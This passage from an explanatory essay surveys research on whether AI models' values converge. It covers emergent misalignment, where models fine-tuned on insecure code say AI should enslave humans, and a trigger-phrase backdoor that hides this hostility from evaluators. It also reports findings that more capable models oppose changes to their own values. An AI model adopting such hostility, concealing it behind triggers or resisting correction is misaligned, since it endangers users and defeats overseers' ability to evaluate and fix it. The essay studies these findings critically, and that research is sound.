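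The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Sometimes it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to a bored user. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and about 6% of the time on a broader set fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. The *Nature* version reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

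Betley and colleagues ran several controls. Models trained on secure code for similar requests stayed well behaved, so further training on code wasn't enough to cause the effect. Other models were trained on the insecure code, but with examples in which the user asked for it for a computer security class. They didn't become hostile either. A third group, trained to comply with harmful requests, accepted such requests far more often than the insecure-code models did but seldom produced hostile views unprompted.

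The account of a model as a mixture of characters explains why the request matters. Imagine that a model starts out giving a 99% chance to a decent assistant and a 1% chance to a malicious one. Let's say that the malicious assistant slips in a security hole half the time and the decent one does so by accident 1% of the time. Each example with an undisclosed hole then multiplies the odds in favour of malice by 50:

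| Examples seen | Odds of malicious to decent | Chance of malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 50 : 99 | 34% |
| 2 | 2,500 : 99 | 96% |

If a teacher asks for insecure code, a decent assistant is about as likely to supply it as a malicious one, so the example hardly changes the odds between the two characters. Anthropic's result with Claude, described in the first section, follows the same pattern. Training on cheating had much less effect when the trainers had asked for it.

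This calculation is not the whole explanation. It leaves out the careless programmer, who writes insecure code without meaning any harm. It also predicts a nearly complete change of character, but the trained GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most questions.

In another experiment, the assistant in the training examples wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The trained model was hostile when the phrase was present and seemed normal without it. The same weights thus supported two opposed dispositions, and an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would have seen only the normal one.

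### The directions that control the change

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI later found internal representations that help to produce this behaviour (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They compared a model's activations before and after the harmful training, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many recurring patterns. One pattern that the training strengthened was most active, in ordinary text, on the words of morally dubious characters. Adding this pattern to the original model's activations made the model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the retrained model made such answers less frequent.

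In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model on different kinds of bad advice, such as harmful medical advice and reckless financial advice. In one copy, they found a direction by subtracting the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned answers. They then removed that direction from other copies, including some trained on a different kind of bad advice. This greatly reduced those copies' misaligned behaviour, so the different kinds of training had moved the copies in much the same direction.

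A 2026 paper by the same group, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asks why training a model to give bad medical advice can make it behave badly in general. When the researchers penalised the model for changing its answers on other subjects, it learned to give bad advice about medicine alone. But general misconduct fitted the training data more efficiently and was more stable when they disturbed the weights. It is apparently a simpler change to the model than misconduct limited to medicine. This resembles the simplicity bias that Huh and colleagues think makes representations alike.

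These results support part of step (4). If a model stored its moral knowledge as separate facts, we would not expect training on insecure code to affect what it says about enslaving humans. A common distinction between good and bad conduct seems to connect the two, and it influences behaviour across many subjects. Someone who expects values to converge can also point out that good conduct generalises for the same reason. Wang and colleagues found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to realign a misaligned model.

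But step (4) as a whole doesn't follow, because a model can represent this distinction and favour either side of it, as with the reversed readouts in the town council example. Emergent misalignment shows that ordinary training can move a real model far toward the opposite side, although the reversal is less exact because the models were hostile only some of the time. A well-organised representation of good and bad may make this easier, because a few thousand examples on one subject can then change a model's conduct across other subjects.

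The shared direction is also weak evidence that separately trained models would be alike. The copies that Soligo and colleagues trained all started from the same weights, so they had the same representation of misconduct before the bad training began. Betley and colleagues found the effect in models from different companies, but similar behaviour doesn't show that the same internal direction caused it.

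### When a stable disposition forms

If post-training determines which character a model usually plays, it matters which stage does so. Developers commonly begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies. They then use preference optimisation (for example, reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which the model learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better.

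*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of several sizes on value-laden questions changed during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning generally set a model's values, and preference optimisation with widely used data seldom changed them much. A likely reason is that the two replies in an ordinary comparison often express similar values. If both replies about immigration are neutral and one is clearer, choosing the clearer one does not train the model to change its position.

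The researchers then built comparisons in which the two replies did differ in values. Training on these could change a model's stance, but how much depended on the algorithm, even with the same preference data. So models trained on identical human choices could end up with different values because their developers chose different algorithms.

This is some evidence against the idea that knowing human values is enough for a model to adopt them. The base models had already been trained on a lot of text about immigration, and the example replies still made a large difference to the position they took. But developers often train on the same public collections of replies, or on replies written by other companies' models. This could give their assistants similar stances even if the structure of the world favoured no particular stance.

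A disposition can also be stable under one kind of training but not another. Supervised fine-tuning can set a disposition that later preference training does not change, but the emergent misalignment experiments changed a finished model's behaviour with more supervised fine-tuning.

### Stated values and chosen actions

*Knowing But Not Doing* found that a model's stance on a question may not predict what it will choose when it has a task to carry out. A larger test shows where stances and choices differ, and why the gap is hard to express as a single number.

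In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to make 132 settings. In each setting, they asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values from a standard psychological theory. Separately, they asked the models to choose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. They varied the wording and averaged the answers.

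For example, on health care in Nigeria, GPT-4o mini disagreed with the value of social power, meaning control and dominance over others, but then chose an action that expressed it. In a setting about religion in the United States, a model agreed with the value of loyalty but chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group.

Each model's choices went against its statements in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases. Agreement looks much worse on Shen and colleagues' main measure, the F1 score, which ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

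The F1 score is low partly because it ignores the cases where a model accepts a value and also acts on it, which are the most common. Let *b* be the number of values a model both rejects in words and acts against, and *m* the number of mismatches. Then

F1 = 2*b* / (2*b* + *m*)

Suppose one model rejects 20 of 100 values in words and acts against 20, with 12 values in both groups. It has 16 mismatches and a score of (2 × 12)/(20 + 20) = 0.6. Another model also rejects 20 in words but acts against only 5, with 3 in both groups. It has 19 mismatches, just three more than the first, but its score is (2 × 3)/(20 + 5) = 0.24. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar pattern. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, it rejected a value in words but then chose the action that expressed it. Shen and colleagues warn that random guessing would score only about 0.3 on data like these.

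The gap also depended on the setting. GPT-4o mini's largest mismatch for the Philippines was on the value of choosing your own goals, but its mismatch on that value was small for the United States. If the model's disposition were as stable as its knowledge, the country shouldn't make this much difference. Some mismatches may reflect sensible attention to circumstances, though, since a person might favour independence in general and still choose to consult the family before moving abroad.

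The "actions" in this test were choices between two sentences, so the test compares two kinds of questionnaire. A model's choices during a real task could differ from both. The seven models are also no longer the strongest available, so their scores are weak evidence of how consistent current models are.

### Agreement before and after a decision

Separately trained models may represent a situation alike and still process it differently when making a choice. *Convergence Without Understanding*, from May 2026, is the most relevant study. Its main comparison covered 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and it repeated some tests on two models with 70 billion or more. The models answered 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

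For each model, the researchers looked for the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be right. They counted the layers before this one as before the decision and the rest as after it. CKA, the measure of similarity between whole kernels, averaged 0.875 before the decision and 0.274 after it.

That first number looks less impressive beside a baseline from a separate comparison, in which untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another. The trained models scored 0.612 in the same comparison, so training had made them less alike. Much of the raw similarity between language models may therefore come from their shared design, the transformer network, rather than from what they have learned about the world. Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA also gives inflated scores to wide networks, which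 may partly explain why the random models scored so high.

Models were also more alike on questions that most got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard questions and 0.89 for easy ones. The researchers suggest that there are only a few correct ways to do a sum, so models that succeed have to work alike, while there are many ways to reach a sensible answer about everyday life. If moral questions are more like everyday ones, two models could give the same verdict for different reasons, and then disagree on a new case where those reasons lead to different answers.

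Another experiment comes close to testing step (4) on a different kind of knowledge. A classifier trained to recognise one model's correct answers from its activations also recognised another model's with 66% accuracy. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that the classifier relied on, only 1.5% of the models' answers changed, or 5.5% in a follow-up with more questions. The models seemed to share information that had little effect on their answers.

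There may have been little shared information, though, since always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Other directions do affect what models say. Yu and colleagues changed models' answers to a moral questionnaire by adding moral directions to their activations, and the direction for misconduct had an even broader effect. Models seem to use some of their representations and not others, so researchers have to test each one by changing it and observing what the model does.

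There are also reasons to doubt the size of the drop after the decision. The last layers of a language model prepare a choice among the word fragments in its vocabulary, and different families of models use different vocabularies, so their late activations could differ even when the models had reasoned alike and were about to give the same answer. The study also reports an average of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 and suggests that the result depends on where the researchers divide the layers. The finding is a reason not to assume that similar inputs lead to similar decisions, but it doesn't establish how differently these models decide.

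### Reward as evidence about values

People, unlike base models, seem to move from learning about values to having them. Someone might say "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I hated it", as if she had discovered a fact about herself. John Wentworth and David Lorell take such remarks literally. They propose that people have beliefs about their own values and update those beliefs using reward as evidence. By reward they mean the brain's signals of pleasure, disgust and so on.

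Their example is a woman or man eating escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time:

1. The food tastes good. This is a reward, so the diner concludes that escamoles are worth eating.
2. Someone explains that they are ant larvae. The diner pictures them squirming and feels disgusted, which lowers the estimate.
3. Someone else says that they are very healthy. This produces no new feeling, but the diner already values health, so the estimate rises again.
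4. On reflection, the diner decides that people feel disgust at any insect in their mouths, whatever they value. The disgust is therefore poor evidence about this dish, and the diner discounts it.

The fourth step works like ordinary reasoning about evidence. If your thermometer reads 40 degrees and you notice it is on a radiator, you stop concluding that the room is hot.

Wentworth and Lorell say that reward in this way bridges the gap between "is" and "ought". It doesn't bridge Hume's gap, because "I value escamoles" only describes the diner. But their proposal suggests what a model might lack if it knows human values and doesn't care about them. The diner's beliefs about her own values guide what she orders, while her beliefs about her neighbour's values only help her predict what he will order. A language model's knowledge of human values could likewise only help it predict what people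 will do. To satisfy step (4), something in its training would have to make that knowledge guide its own choices.

The proposal also needs to explain what the diner's beliefs are about. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell compare values to an object that exists only in a computer-generated video. Viewers can still recognise the object from one moment to the next, make predictions about it and find a scratch they had missed. For Wentworth and Lorell, it is "a thing" because a single object is the simplest explanation for the pictures. Similarly, someone has real values to the extent that one consistent set of values explains most of her rewards. They accept that a person's rewards might not fit together in this way.

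This gives them a test for whether a person's values have changed or the person has only learned more about those values. A man who thought he wanted power might find that the idea of trampling on his colleagues sickens him. If he would always have felt that way, he was wrong about his values. But if having children alters his rewards for years, his values have changed. Rats that dislike very salty water will seek it out when their bodies are short of salt. It is simpler to say that they valued the right balance of salt all along than that they gained a new value.

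Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's reward system might inform AI safety, agrees that desires shift as people learn, but doubts that they converge on anything one could call a person's true values. Drugs show why he might be right. Wentworth and Lorell treat the rush from a drug as a fault in the reward signal. Byrnes replies that some users say the drug is wonderful and that they want more of it. He thinks people call the craving their own desire if they like the idea of being someone who takes the drug, and an intrusion if they don't. If so, people already need some values to decide which rewards count as reliable evidence, and two people with the same rewards could decide differently.

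Rewards also differ from one person to another. A child whose friends admire hard work may come to feel good about doing her duty. If her parents had encouraged her to solve puzzles instead, she might have come to feel good about that. Both versions of her could learn about their own values with perfect accuracy and agree about everything else in the world, and they would still want different things.

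Present AI systems learn from reward somewhat differently. In most reinforcement learning, the training program uses a numerical reward to adjust the model's weights, and the model doesn't receive that number as input or assess its reliability. A model could represent what its trainers reward and reason about it, but the adjustment happens either way. A model therefore has no obvious counterpart to the diner's fourth step, in which she decides that her disgust was misleading and overrides it.

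On this account, whether models' values converge depends largely on the signals they receive in training. Two models that learned about the world from the same text could end up with different values if one company rewarded frankness and another rewarded keeping users happy. Similar rewards would make similar values more likely, but *Value Drifts* found that different algorithms can produce different stances even from the same preference data.

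## Whether models' values grow more alike as models improve

Researchers can partly test step (5) of the extension argument, that capable models converge in values, by asking many models the same questions and checking whether the answers become more alike as models become more capable. The answers are elicited values, which may differ from what a model does in a real task. The studies have conflicting results about the trend, and a trend alone wouldn't show its cause.

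### From forced choices to a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran the most direct test. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, because the order can affect the answer. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so by default their program selects only about 9,000, favouring the most informative.

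They then turned the choices into a utility function, with one number per outcome. Models don't always answer the same way, so the method treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose the square root is 1 for every pair. If a model picks $5,000 over a parrot 84% of the time, the money's utility is higher by 1, because Φ(1) = 0.84. If it picks the parrot over a coffee mug 69% of the time, the parrot is higher by 0.5. The money should then be 1.5 above the mug, and the model should pick it 93% of the time. If it picks the mug half the time instead, these utilities don't describe its preferences.

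Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on choices they had held back. The utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The fit was generally better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

### The evidence that utilities converge

Mazeika and colleagues took the cosine between the lists of utilities for every pair among 21 models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and GPT families. They found that models with higher MMLU scores had more similar utilities. They also compared each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score, and the differences in utilities within these groups shrank as scores rose. They present the cosines as a coloured grid, which makes the direction of the trend easier to see than its size.

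They suspect that overlapping pretraining data causes the convergence, and suggest that evaluative representations may converge as descriptive ones do. This is close to the extension argument, but they offer it as a hypothesis.

The models also agreed on some disputed questions. When Mazeika and colleagues elicited utilities for 150 US policy proposals, most models fell into a tight cluster on the political left, while simulated US politicians were spread much more widely. Llama 3.3 70B played each politician and may have exaggerated how far apart they are.

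Not all of the shared values were reassuring. More capable models were more opposed to gaining power by force, but also to future changes in their values. Instrumental convergence predicts the second tendency, though models could also have learned it from stories about machines that refuse to be reprogrammed.

Smaller models' answers are noisier, which could produce some of the trend by itself. A model that picks option A whatever it says will choose each outcome half the time once the order is swapped, so its fitted utilities will be mostly noise. Two noisy lists look different even if the preferences behind them are the same. For correlations, the usual formula is

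observed similarity = underlying similarity × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the shares of the variation in each list that aren't noise. Suppose the underlying similarity is always 0.8. If *r* is 0.4 for two small models, the observed similarity is 0.32. If it is 0.9 for two large ones, the observed similarity is 0.72. The preferences would appear to converge although they hadn't changed at all.

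The choice of models matters too. The seven models with the highest MMLU scores come from only three families, and three of them are Llama models, which probably share much of their training. The grid includes no Claude, Gemini or Grok models, and its most capable model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

### What forced choices leave out

Some of the best-known results in *Utility Engineering* concern trade-offs between lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the utility a model assigned to saving *N* lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country the model would exchange for one in another. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones. Because utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, a modest difference in utility can produce a ratio this large. If *a* is 0.5 for both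 countries, a difference of 1.15 in *b* gives a ratio of ten.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether the ranking of countries depended on forcing the model to choose. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral answer, its scores were more uniform. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked about their preferences in general, the models chose one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

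*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' preferences among films, argues that developers train models to avoid value judgements, and that forced choices bring out leanings this training hides. Those leanings may be real but weak. Someone who doesn't care whether she has tea or coffee might say "tea" every time you make her choose, but she wouldn't pay extra for it. Forced choices could similarly make models appear to share strong values when they only break ties in the same way.

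Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's utilities change with the task it is doing. They had five models compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also when asked directly. The overall ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Trade-offs changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

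Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least. In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them when asked the bare question. A study that uses only the bare question could therefore find that two models are alike when they would differ in ordinary use.

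Yet the models shifted in similar ways. In a separate test, Trhlik and colleagues asked the models questions such as which of two countries had better "vibes" or cooler people. Compared with its own average, each of the five models favoured richer countries more when it answered the question on its own and poorer countries more when it wrote a video script. If models learn from the same text how opinions vary between settings, they could come to vary in the same way without converging on one fixed set of values.

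In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) question whether the utilities extend to new outcomes. If a model prefers a vaccine that works for two years to a new concert hall, it should also prefer a vaccine that works for ten years to the concert hall. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote three worse and three better versions of each, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

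Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of these comparisons and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1%. With reasoning, they passed 58.6% and 74.3%. The test is strict, since a model fails if it picks one version ten times out of 20 and the next version nine times, but that doesn't explain why the larger model did worse. If a model's preferences can reverse when an outcome improves slightly, then agreement between two models on 500 sentences may not hold for other sentences.

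### Differences between developers

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, reports the opposite trend. He had 21 models from six developers rate 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one scene, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same scenes for a study published in 2015.

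The models roughly agreed with the Americans about which kinds of wrong were worse. On average, though, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. Models from the same developer tended to make similar judgments. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average than the smaller ones.

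Kirgis also says that the differences between models grow with capability. His evidence for this is weaker, because the more capable models mostly moved away from the Americans in the same direction. Suppose Americans rate a disloyal act 2.0, two older models rate it 2.2 and 1.6, and their successors rate it 1.1 and 0.9. Both successors are further from the Americans, but the gap between the models has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.2. But models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI stayed closer to the Americans than the newer ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so some gaps between developers may have widened. To find out, one would need to measure how far apart the models are at each level of capability.

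Kirgis calls his results preliminary because he had few scenes, few answers per scene and only one human sample. Wording could also matter. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that models answered moral choices inconsistently when researchers varied the phrasing, and a survey with one phrasing would miss that inconsistency.

A much larger study also found differences between developers. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their models to behave. They generated requests that set two legitimate values against each other. In one request, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely save 50%.

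They gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each reply from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. Of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of them. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. Differences between developers were less clear for some other values, including social equity and justice.

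These figures don't show how often models disagree in everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult and rewrote many of them to favor one side. A Claude model also did the scoring and described what was distinctive about each model's values, so its outlook may have influenced the finding about Claude.

The study suggests that agreement between models comes from clear rules. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five broke it in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, but in only 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. The researchers attribute this to rules that are vague or contradict each other. If so, models without clear guidance don't reliably apply the same values, even when they come from the same company.

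### Moral Machine dilemmas

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) found that larger models judge more like people. The Moral Machine experiment collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto gave similar dilemmas to 75 model configurations, with between 0.27 billion and about 1,000 billion parameters. For some of the commercial models, he relied on published estimates of size.

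The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as age, legality and whether a character is a human or a pet. For each factor, Takemoto estimated how much it changes the chance that the model spares a character. If a model spares humans 85% of the time and pets 25% of the time in otherwise comparable situations, the effect of species is 0.60. The nine effects form a vector, and *D* is the distance between the model's vector and the average human one. Writing *S* for the model's size, he found that

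*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer to the human average, since 10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation in the logarithm of *D*. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among smaller models.

The larger models' distances also varied less. Takemoto suggests that larger models may be converging on a shared moral profile that reflects the range of views in their training data, or that they may simply be more consistent and predictable, without converging on a single set of values.

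Models can be equally far from people in different directions, so a smaller spread in *D* is not enough to support the first reading. Two models that are both 0.5 from the human average can be anywhere between 0 and 1 apart. The largest possible gap between them shrinks as *D* shrinks, but only slowly.

The second reading can explain the trend if small models have human-like leanings that noise obscures. A model that answers at random has effects near zero on all nine factors. If its answers became steadier, these effects would move towards the human effects, even if its leanings stayed the same. Researchers could test this by asking each model the same questions many times and correcting for the noise, as with the utilities.

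### How these results can all be right

The results depend heavily on which items a study includes. Suppose two models have these utilities:

| | Cure for Alzheimer's | Nuclear war | Abolishing the death penalty | Keeping the death penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | −3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Model B | 3 | −3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The cosine between the two lists is 17.5 / 18.5, or about 0.95, although the models disagree completely about the death penalty. The cosine for the last two columns alone is −1. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* cover a very wide range, which favours a high score, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked for cases where two reasonable values conflict. But easy items can't fully explain the agreement in *Utility Engineering*, because the models also clustered on disputed US policies.

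The studies also cover different models. Takemoto's smallest models have well under a billion parameters and may struggle to follow a dilemma, while Kirgis tested only fairly capable assistants. Models may become more like people as they learn to answer sensibly, then less like people as each company trains them to its own preferences. That would fit the results of both studies, but neither was designed to test it.

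Whether a model has moved closer to people also depends on which people it is compared with. Takemoto compared models with an average over participants from many countries, and Kirgis compared them with a sample of Americans. A model could move toward one and away from the other. Comparisons of kernels likewise depend on the measure used, and Doshi and colleagues say they favour local measures because those support the Platonic hypothesis.

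Some research finds no trend. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared models of different sizes in the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families and found no systematic link between a model's size and how far it endorsed limits on human rights. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked models to simulate demand for travel to US airports. The simulated preferences differed greatly between families and between sizes of the same model. Travel demand isn't a moral value, but the result counts against a general rule that larger models agree more about what people want.

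### What agreement would show

Even if better studies found that models' values converge, each of the three views could explain the result, one by similar post-training, another by shared text and the third by real structure in the world.

The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows why agreement can't decide between these explanations. For the world and shared text,

P(world | agreement) / P(text | agreement) = [P(world) / P(text)] × [P(agreement | world) / P(agreement | text)]

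If both explanations make agreement 90% likely, the ratio of those two probabilities is 1, so someone who thought shared text was three times as likely as the other explanation before the studies should still think so afterwards.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* gives a good example of how words can match across languages even when the thing they name doesn't exist. "Dragon" has almost the same place among English words as "dragão" has among Portuguese ones, near the words for serpents and monsters. Models could likewise agree on what is good because people write about it in similar ways. Moral facts may still exist, since words for real things, such as "tiger" and "tigre", match as well, but a moral realist needs evidence for them other than agreement between models.

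To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary one while holding the others fixed. They could train models on writing from different societies or centuries and give them all the same post-training. If the models still agreed where the texts differed, shared text would be a poor explanation. To isolate post-training, they could compare base models with the assistants made from them. Takemoto mostly avoided base models because they often answer such questions unreliably, so his results can't separate the two influences. Kirgis thinks post-training could explain why models cluster by developer, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it does.

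In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues deliberately changed a model's values by simulating an assembly of US citizens and training Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the assembly's preferences. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell. Developers can therefore move at least a small model away from the values it would otherwise share with other models. The experiment does not show whether a much more capable model would be as easy to change.

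### Kernels and utilities are different quantities

A kernel assigns a number to each pair of outcomes, while a utility function assigns a number to each outcome. In the town council example, models with the same kernel had opposite utilities. Two models can also have the same utilities but different kernels. Suppose one model represents a peace treaty as (1, 0) and a cure for malaria as (0, 1), and scores them with the readout (1, 1). Another represents both as (1, 0) and uses the readout (1, 0). Both models give each outcome a utility of 1, but the similarity between the two outcomes is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

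If both measures rose, it would therefore take a further study to show whether the two rises were connected. No published study appears to have compared kernels and utilities across the same set of models. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) comes closest. It collected people's judgements of how similar 50 actions were and their ratings of actions on ten values, and measured how well language models' representations matched the similarity judgements. The match was 0.396 for GPT-4 and 0.363 for GPT-4o. But the study compares models with people, and the extension argument needs a comparison between models.

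*Utility Engineering* also reports training simple classifiers to predict a model's utilities from its activations. These did little better than chance for a Llama model with one billion parameters, but almost as well as the fitted utilities for one with 70 billion. Larger models seem to encode their preferences in a form that is easy to read out, though this doesn't show that different models encode them alike.

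With the same 21 models, researchers could compute both measures for all 210 pairs and test whether pairs with more similar kernels also have more similar utilities. They would have to compare pairs of about equal capability, because both measures could rise with capability without affecting each other, just as children's feet and vocabularies both grow with age.

They could also compare a model with a copy that has become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. If the two models' kernels were nearly the same but their utilities differed greatly, a shared representation would not be enough for shared values. If the kernel changed as much as the utilities did, representations and values would be more closely connected than the town council example suggests.
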